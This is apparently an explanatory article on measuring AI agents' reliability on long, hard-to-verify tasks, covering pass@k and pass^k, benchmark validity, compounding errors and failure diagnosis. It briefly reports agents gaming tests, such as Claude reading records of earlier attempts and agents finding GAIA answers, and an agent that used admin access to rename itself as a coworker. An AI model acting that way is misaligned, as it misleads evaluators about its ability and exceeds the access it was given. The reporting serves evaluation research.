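# Measuring how reliable AI agents are on long tasks that are hard to check

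## What does it mean to test an AI agent's capability and its reliability?

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. To repair a broken program, for example, an agent can open the files, change the code, run the program, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours. Before a company gives an agent such work, it needs to know what the agent can do at all and how dependably it will do it. Researchers call the first capability and the second reliability, but a single test score often doesn't separate them.

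### One coding task, from instruction to score

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses an example task to show the parts of a test. A program lets someone get past the login by leaving the password field empty, and the agent is told to close this security hole.

A model only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and limits during a task. When the model writes a command to read a file, the harness runs the command and returns the file's contents to the model. This cycle repeats until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the harness together. Evaluators also try to start every attempt from a clean copy of the computing environment, so that nothing left from earlier attempts affects the result. In some of Anthropic's internal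 tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining records of earlier attempts that were still on the machine.

When the agent stops, a grader decides whether the attempt succeeded. A grader can be a test program, a person or another model. In the login example, two unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour) try an empty password and a missing one, and they pass if the software rejects both. Anthropic's example adds other graders to show the range. A language model, called an LLM judge in this role, scores the quality of the code against a rubric (a written list of criteria), standard tools scan the code for errors, and a further check looks for the blocked login in the security log. Most real coding tests use only unit tests for correctness and a rubric for quality. Where possible, the grader examines the final state of the environment and ignores the agent's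 own account of it. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark, has agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes each task as having a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of tests and a reference solution. The reference solution shows that the task is possible and that the tests accept a correct answer. Another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses real bug reports from popular Python projects. An attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed. Both benchmarks depend on ground truth, which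 is an agreed correct result that a grader can use to score an attempt. The main score is usually the share of tasks that the agent solves on a single attempt.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks ten times, and each succeeds in 80 of its 100 attempts. The first is steady and always completes the same eight tasks and fails the other two. The second is erratic and fails one attempt in five at random, whatever the task. Both score 80% on a benchmark that reports averages.

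After a few weeks with the steady agent, a user knows which two jobs to keep for a person and can trust the agent with the other eight. The erratic agent might fail at any of the ten. If a user gives it the same job on three separate days, it will succeed on all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

The erratic agent has the advantage that it can do all ten tasks. A user who can easily recognise a failed attempt can run it again until it succeeds. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time, and reliability is how dependably it does what it can do, across repeated runs and changed conditions. By these definitions, the erratic agent is more capable and the steady agent is more reliable. Researchers measure capability with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

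Repeated runs measure only part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it copes with changes, such as a user writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, so that a user knows when to check its work. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how much damage the failures do. An average success rate doesn't capture this, because a misformatted reply and a deleted database each count as one failed task. They treat all four dimensions as separate from capability, and their measurements of 15 models on two benchmarks support this,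 since recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

Real agents fall between the steady one and the erratic one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives an example. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Always" should be read with some caution, because METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% on a task would still pass all six runs about a quarter of the time.

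Capability and reliability also call for different test conditions. To find the upper limit of a model's ability, an evaluator may rewrite the prompt repeatedly until the model does its best. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends such efforts for capability tests and warns that without them a test can badly misjudge what a model can do. For reliability or typical performance, it tells evaluators to make sure that their observations reflect how the model would perform in practice. A company can learn little from a success rate measured after a week of prompt adjustments about what its customers will see if they type the request once.

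### How far a result can be verified

Both kinds of test need a grader that can tell success from failure, which is much easier for some tasks than others. A task is verifiable to the degree that a grader can check its result quickly, cheaply and accurately. It helps to assess speed, cost and accuracy separately, and to ask whether experts agree on what counts as success.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the work of checking an answer with the work of producing it. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. A competition maths problem becomes trivial to check once the grader has the answer key, and once someone has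 written good tests for a piece of code, running them quickly replaces tedious review.

A bug fix with unit tests is among the easier tasks to check. Someone has to write the tests first, but they then run quickly, cost almost nothing to repeat and return the same verdict each time. Those verdicts are usually accurate, but not always. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which agents passed the tests without a correct fix on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Experts mostly agree on whether the bug is gone, but they agree less on whether the new code is good. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which studied 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, found that agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it was, because of thin test coverage,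 poor formatting or general quality.

A market report is much harder to grade. A program can check some parts, such as a company's revenue last quarter, against published figures, but there is no answer key for the whole report. Anthropic notes that experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, that the correct answer shifts as the underlying sources change, and that longer, more open-ended documents leave more room for mistakes. What counts as "well-sourced" also depends on the purpose, since the investigation before an acquisition requires a different standard from a quick market scan. An expert can grade such a report, but this is slow and expensive. An LLM judge with a rubric is faster and cheaper, but its verdicts can vary from run to run, and someone has to compare them regularly with those of human experts before trusting them.

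Choosing a research direction is among the hardest tasks to check. Suppose an agent recommends that a laboratory spend two years on one idea and drop another. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* recounts a common argument among AI researchers that feedback on such choices takes very long to arrive, and that even peer review often cannot establish how much an idea will matter. Checking the choice properly means waiting for the results, and even then nobody knows what the abandoned idea would have produced. Experienced researchers can reject a plainly bad proposal in minutes, but ranking the plausible ones is slow, expensive and error-prone, and researchers disagree about the order.

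### Whether a test measures what its makers say it measures

A benchmark can have a quick and accurate grader and still be uninformative, because its tasks may have little to do with the ability named in its title. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists needed the idea because nobody can observe traits like personality directly, and the same is true of "reasoning" in a language model.

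In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. For each benchmark, the review separated the ability of interest, the task that stands in for it and the scoring method. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving grade-school word problems, and an answer scores if it exactly matches the correct one. A benchmark can lack validity because the task represents the ability poorly or because the scoring method measures performance on the task poorly. For example, school exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

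The main finding was that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark validly measured its subject. Just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the others cannot tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The review covers papers from six academic conferences between 2018 and 2024, so it misses many benchmarks that companies publish themselves. One reviewer read most of the papers alone, and where two people read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Errors of that size could change the individual percentages but are unlikely to change the overall findings.

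Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on models' scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks measured different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. One benchmark meant to measure social bias ranked the models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. All of the benchmarks used single exchanges, so the study did not test agents working over many steps.

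Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity in agent benchmarks. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. *Outcome validity* means that a passing grade indicates success. The two login-repair tests described above lack outcome validity, because a program that rejected every password, including correct ones, would pass both. Zhu and colleagues found a failure of task validity in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should recognise this and decline. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined in detail, seven had flaws in task validity and seven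 had flaws in outcome validity.

### Why length and weak ground truth come together

Much of the work that companies now give to agents is hard to test because it is long, and much of it is hard to test because it has weak ground truth. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it, and its parts must depend on each other. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Length alone raises the cost of testing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) notes that reference solutions become more expensive and slower to collect and validate as tasks grow longer and more realistic. According to *Tracking difficulty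 with feature portfolios*, even the time a human expert needs is getting hard to measure.

Long tasks are usually hard to check, largely because they leave more decisions to the worker. A twenty-minute task is often a piece that somebody has already cut out of a larger project and specified. Over several weeks, a worker has to decide what to do next, what to leave out and when the result is good enough, and each of those decisions is open to dispute. *Benchmarking real work* calls tasks "fuzzy" to the degree that they are hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether the agent reached it. The essay says that long software work probably contains more fuzzy tasks, but bases this on experience rather than measurement. Some long tasks are still easy to check. If an agent rewrites a large program in another programming language, its work can be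 checked against the old program, because the two should behave the same way. Short tasks can also be nearly impossible to check. Wei's example is a novel diet, which takes a sentence to propose and years to test.

Simple tests of whether an agent reached its goal also become less informative as tasks get longer, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. A single pass or fail at the end of a week's work doesn't show which parts went well, and an agent may pass the test without having done the job.

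Benchmarks tend to hide the connection because they rarely include fuzzy tasks. Developers want tests that they can run automatically and often, which restricts them to tasks that are "clean" and closed-ended, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR lists automatic scoring among the systematic differences between its own tasks and real ones, because such scoring tends to remove open-endedness and the need for value judgments. The long tasks in a benchmark are therefore likely to be easier to check than long tasks in general, and an agent's score on them may overstate how well it would do on others.

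Users also need agents to be more reliable when their work is hard to check. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) estimates that some tasks where failures have serious consequences and results are hard to verify are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. An agent that fails one login repair in five is a nuisance, because the tests catch the failure and the agent can try again. But a client who orders market reports from an agent with the same failure rate has no quick way to tell which reports are bad.

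## Why do small errors matter more as tasks get longer?

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail most long tasks. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the task fail. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances on another, the agent completes the task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 100-step task about 90% of the time.

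By the same formula, the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s is n = ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, n is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. This tenfold cut in the error rate lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate, but it raises the score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point.

### An agent with a half-life

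Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used time instead. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes that a human would need for the work. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the same curve as radioactive decay. If T50 is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

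S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours completes a 10-hour task half the time, and its chance of completing a task of t hours is 2^(−t/10). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives t = 10 × log₂(1/0.8), so the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours. By the same calculation, it would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 9 minutes or less.

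Ord found that this curve fitted METR's results on 170 tasks roughly as well as the logistic curve that METR uses. But his model predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon (the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time) is about a third of its 50% horizon, while METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that were only a sixth to a quarter as long as the 50% ones.

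In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard rate is constant. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k). When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI models, with every model below 1, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the agent with a 10-hour half-life completes 20% of 40-hour tasks, where a constant rate predicts 6%. On short tasks it does worse than a constant rate predicts. Its 80% horizon drops from 3.2 hours to 1.5, and its 99% horizon from 9 minutes to about 30 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

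A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate fall over time even if agents don't become safer as they get further into a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, and in each hour it fails 50% of the remaining hard tasks and 5% of the remaining easy ones. It then fails 27.5% of all tasks in the first hour but only about 20% of the remaining ones in the second, because most of those are easy. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

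### Whether a step stays equally easy

The formula p^n also assumes that a step is as easy at the end of a task as at the beginning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

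The tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by the 15th turn even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, although both did well on the first.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, whereas p^n assumes it stays constant. This could have been because the model had more text to read, or because that text contained its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the past answers were correct, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it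 happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to contain more.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling models to check their previous answers gave mixed results, partly because they also made mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns from the text worked better, but this is only possible when the agent no longer needs them.

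Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These 2025 scores are out of date, but they show how small differences compound. If each model's chance of error were the same at every step, the scores would correspond to about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8% accuracy per step. An advantage of less than 0.2 percentage points per step would then let GPT-5 add 18 times as many numbers as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

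Newer work suggests that the damage depends on the task and the model. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same Qwen3 models and found that they still did well on a counter task where they had failed on the running total. The counter task only required adding one at each step, with no lookup. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed two wrong earlier answers before spatial-reasoning problems. For GPT-4.1, success on a problem without the wrong answers was only weakly correlated with success with them (0.13). The correlation was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73). These correlations show whether a model still solves the same problems, but not how far its overall accuracy drops.

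A step can also become harder before the agent has made any mistake. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next, and ran 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the second half as a new task, the error rate returned to that of a short task. Both models are small and the arithmetic is artificial, so the size of the effect may be different for agents, but these results are a reason to doubt that per-step accuracy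 on short tasks predicts success on long ones.

### How much recovery helps

Agents notice and repair some of their errors. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and r the share of errors that the agent repairs. If only unrepaired errors ruin the task, the chance of success over n steps becomes (1 − e(1 − r))^n.

Researchers have measured r for several agents. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents working on websites and in desktop programs. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents repaired 725 (52%) without help, often within a few steps. On the web tasks, agents repaired only 66 of 201 errors (33%), but those runs also used a different model and harness, which may explain the difference. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, recovered from 19% of its erroneous steps in conversations that required tools.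 The table below applies these rates to an agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps.

| Share of errors repaired | Success on 100 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 steps |
| 19% (Qwen3-8B) | 44% | 85 steps |
| 33% (web tasks) | 51% | 103 steps |
| 52% (web and desktop tasks together) | 62% | 143 steps |
| 90% (hypothetical) | 90% | 693 steps |

Fixing nine out of ten errors helps an agent as much as making a tenth as many. Agents have become better at fixing their errors over time. METR read transcripts of failed runs and found that a later model adapted to mistakes much better than a GPT-4 agent from 2023, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

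The calculation probably overstates agents' reliability on long tasks, because it treats all errors as equally easy to repair. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that typed the departure city into the browser's address bar while looking for flights. The mistake was visible on the screen, so the agent recognised it one step later. A wrong assumption in a plan may produce no visible sign for hours, and by then other work depends on it.

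### How success falls in different kinds of work

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured the decline on tasks closer to real work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long a human would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, totaling 23,392 runs. In the standard harness, average success on a single attempt fell from 76% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 60% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes. It was 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours and 52% on longer tasks.

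The decline varied greatly by type of work. The next table gives the average partial credit, where 1 means the agent completed every part of the task.

| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, which helps explain the difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The agent therefore has fewer chances to go wrong on the document task.

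The results are also evidence against a constant hazard rate per human minute. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of the tasks of up to 5 minutes and about 80% of the longest tasks, which take at least 24 times as long. A constant rate would predict success on at most 17% of the longest tasks (0.929^24 ≈ 0.17).

Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success falls faster than p^n. To get this result, they assume that tasks in the second group have twice as many steps as the shortest ones, and tasks in the third group four times as many. They attribute the extra failures to correlated errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But for a given average error rate, correlation makes a flawless run more likely. If an agent makes 100 errors in 100 runs of 100 steps each, all in the same run, the other 99 runs succeed. If the errors were independent, only about 37 runs would succeed.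 A better explanation for any faster decline is that the error rate rises on longer tasks, as it did in experiments by Sinha and colleagues and by Zhao.

Some runs appeared to collapse into disorganised behaviour, which Khanal and colleagues call a meltdown. On the longest tasks, they detected meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these were two of the best models. The other eight models had rates between 0% and 4%. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns. However, their detector is crude. At the threshold they chose, it flags a run only if the agent uses at least four different tools in five consecutive calls. It would miss an agent that keeps repeating one useless command, and it could flag one with good reason to switch tools.

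One of the two harnesses let agents save notes to a scratchpad, which then appeared in the prompt on every turn. This memory tool didn't improve any model's partial credit on tasks longer than 30 minutes, and it made six of the ten models worse. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Notes take steps to write and input tokens to reread, and each run was limited to 70 steps and 120,000 input tokens. The result is therefore evidence against one simple kind of memory under tight limits, and other designs might do better. The same limits may also explain part of the general decline on long tasks.

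### Why failures on long tasks are hard to diagnose

When a ten-step task fails, someone can read the whole record and find the mistake, but on a long task the mistake may come long before its visible result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. These figures may be imprecise because Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had also labelled, Claude placed the original mistake earlier than the step people had marked as decisive.

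Wang and colleagues open with a run in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A pass-or-fail grade at the end would show only that the agent never copied the code.

In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Sometimes an agent has to choose before any such evidence exists. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on decisions from long projects and found that they chose worst when the consequences appeared only in much later work. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting changed accuracy by only −0.2 percentage points for one OpenAI model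 and +2.2 for another.

According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), tracing a failure by hand through hundreds of steps is "prohibitively expensive", and different people may blame different steps. Automatic methods are still weak. On the 1,140 long runs in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the best method identified the exact step of the original mistake 24% of the time, compared with 13% for the strongest earlier method. All six methods did worse on these runs than on an older collection of shorter ones.

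Some errors come from outside the agent. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs of one system and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so anyone who saw only that answer would have blamed the agents' reasoning.

A late diagnosis also makes the damage harder to undo. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves copies of the agent's context and working environment during a run, so that the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks. But going back helps only if the agent then does something different. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs, but that in 56 the restored agent would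 have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

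## How is reliability measured?

Evaluators measure reliability by running the same task several times, because a single run doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. They summarise the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises towards the share of tasks that the agent can ever solve, and pass^k falls towards the share that it always solves.

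### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an evaluator runs a task n times and c of the runs succeed. The estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. C(n, k) counts every group of k runs that the evaluator could pick, C(c, k) counts the groups that contain only successes, and C(n−c, k) counts the groups that contain only failures. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, there are 28 possible pairs of runs. Fifteen pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 15/28 (54%) and pass@2 is 27/28 (96%).

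Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler but overstates reliability on average. If an agent with a true success rate of 50% attempts a task twice, its chance of succeeding both times is 25%. The observed rate is 1 in a quarter of cases, 0.5 in half and 0 in the rest, so its square averages 37.5%. The formula for pass^2 gives 1 in a quarter of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages the correct 25%.

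The evaluator makes these estimates for each task and then averages them over tasks. The order of these steps matters. The steady and erratic agents from earlier both have an average success rate of 80%, but the steady agent's pass^8 is 80%, while the erratic agent's is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Their pass@8 scores are 80% and more than 99.99%, respectively. An evaluator who averaged the success rates first and then took the eighth power would get about 17% for both agents.

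### From τ-bench to current agents

Researchers already used pass@k for code generation when *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k. The new measure suits customer service, where an agent usually gets one chance with each customer. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a customer played by a language model and changes orders or bookings under a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The customer's request stays the same across runs but the wording varies, so pass^k here also reflects how well the agent copes with different conversations.

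The best agent at the time, built on GPT-4o, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the share of tasks solved on all eight of eight attempts, was below 25%. With the same average, pass^8 would have been 61% if the agent had solved the same tasks every time, and about 2% if every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success.

Agents from 2026 still show a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran each of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts (pass^20). For Kimi-K3, an open model, the figures were 57.4% and 17.6%. Another open model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

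The choice of measure sometimes reverses the ranking of models. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on work at two simulated banks. The table gives the results for 25 tasks in which the agent deals with a simulated bank employee who supplies information and can change the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
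|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok could do the most tasks but completed none of them on every attempt, while GPT-6.1 Sol could do the fewest but was the most dependable. Each task is worth four percentage points in the last two columns, so the order might change on another set of tasks. Rupawalla also points out that pass^k predicts future runs only if the attempts are independent and the agent stays the same. An outage that hits many runs at once would break the first assumption, and a model update would break the second.

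A stable benchmark score is weak evidence of reliability on individual tasks. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the same model ran the whole benchmark five times. Its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of less than one point. But the agent passed 15 of the 32 test scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Failures on some scenarios offset successes on others, so the overall score barely changed.

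### Putting numbers on the four dimensions

Pass^k combines ability with consistency, so a low score can mean that the agent can't do many of the tasks, or that it can do them but often makes mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve metrics for their four dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) to measure reliability separately from ability.

Their main metric for consistency is

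outcome consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if half of the runs succeed. The steady agent therefore scores 1 and the erratic agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the metric means little without the success rate beside it. In one Bank-World task, the four models charged a customer twice for the same fees in 27 of 32 attempts, which is consistent but no use to the bank. Two further parts of the consistency score measure whether the agent takes similar actions each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.

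Robustness compares success rates before and after a change. For changes in wording, the metric is

prompt robustness = success rate with reworded instructions / success rate with the original ones

with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% when users phrase the same requests differently scores 0.85. The other two robustness metrics use the same ratio for faults in the agent's tools and for changes in the format of its data.

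For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is that it succeeded, as a number c between 0 and 1. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the steady agent says 0.8 after every task. It scores 0.84 and is well calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate, but a user can't tell which two of the ten tasks failed. If the agent said 1 after its eight successes and 0 after its two failures, it would score 1. The ability to tell successes from failures is called discrimination, and an agent can be well calibrated without it.

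The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks on which the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a rule on 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.25, scores 0.995. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because including it in the average would hide rare disasters.

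### How much reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others that contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. It also received five rewordings of each task, and in a further test its tools failed at random 20% of the time.

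Reliability rose much less than accuracy. In the latest results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their overall reliability scores all lie between 0.69 and 0.87. The most recently added models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. They were also slightly more reliable on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

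Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA and got worse in some of the latest models. Most agents handled tool faults well, while their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task.

Reliability and accuracy scores need to be compared with care because their scales behave differently. The agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents, because an agent that nearly always fails is nearly always consistent. Robustness is above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 agents, so it has little room to rise. The four most accurate agents have outcome consistencies of 0.81 to 0.87. An agent with their accuracy that failed at random on every task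 would score below 0.5, so these four are closer to an agent that gets the same result each time it repeats a task than to one that fails at random. Even so, a score of 0.85 over five runs means that roughly one task in five had mixed results, which is a lot for work that nobody checks.

These scores also differ from those in the paper's first version, published in February 2026. An error in the original formula gave a consistency of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree. The Princeton group corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the error, and also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers.

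The objection that sufficiently capable models will become reliable without separate work is only partly right. An agent with an average success rate of 99% can't have an outcome consistency below 0.96, but at 80%, the highest accuracy on the tracker, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. High accuracy also doesn't limit how much damage the remaining failures do.

### Whether one score can serve every use

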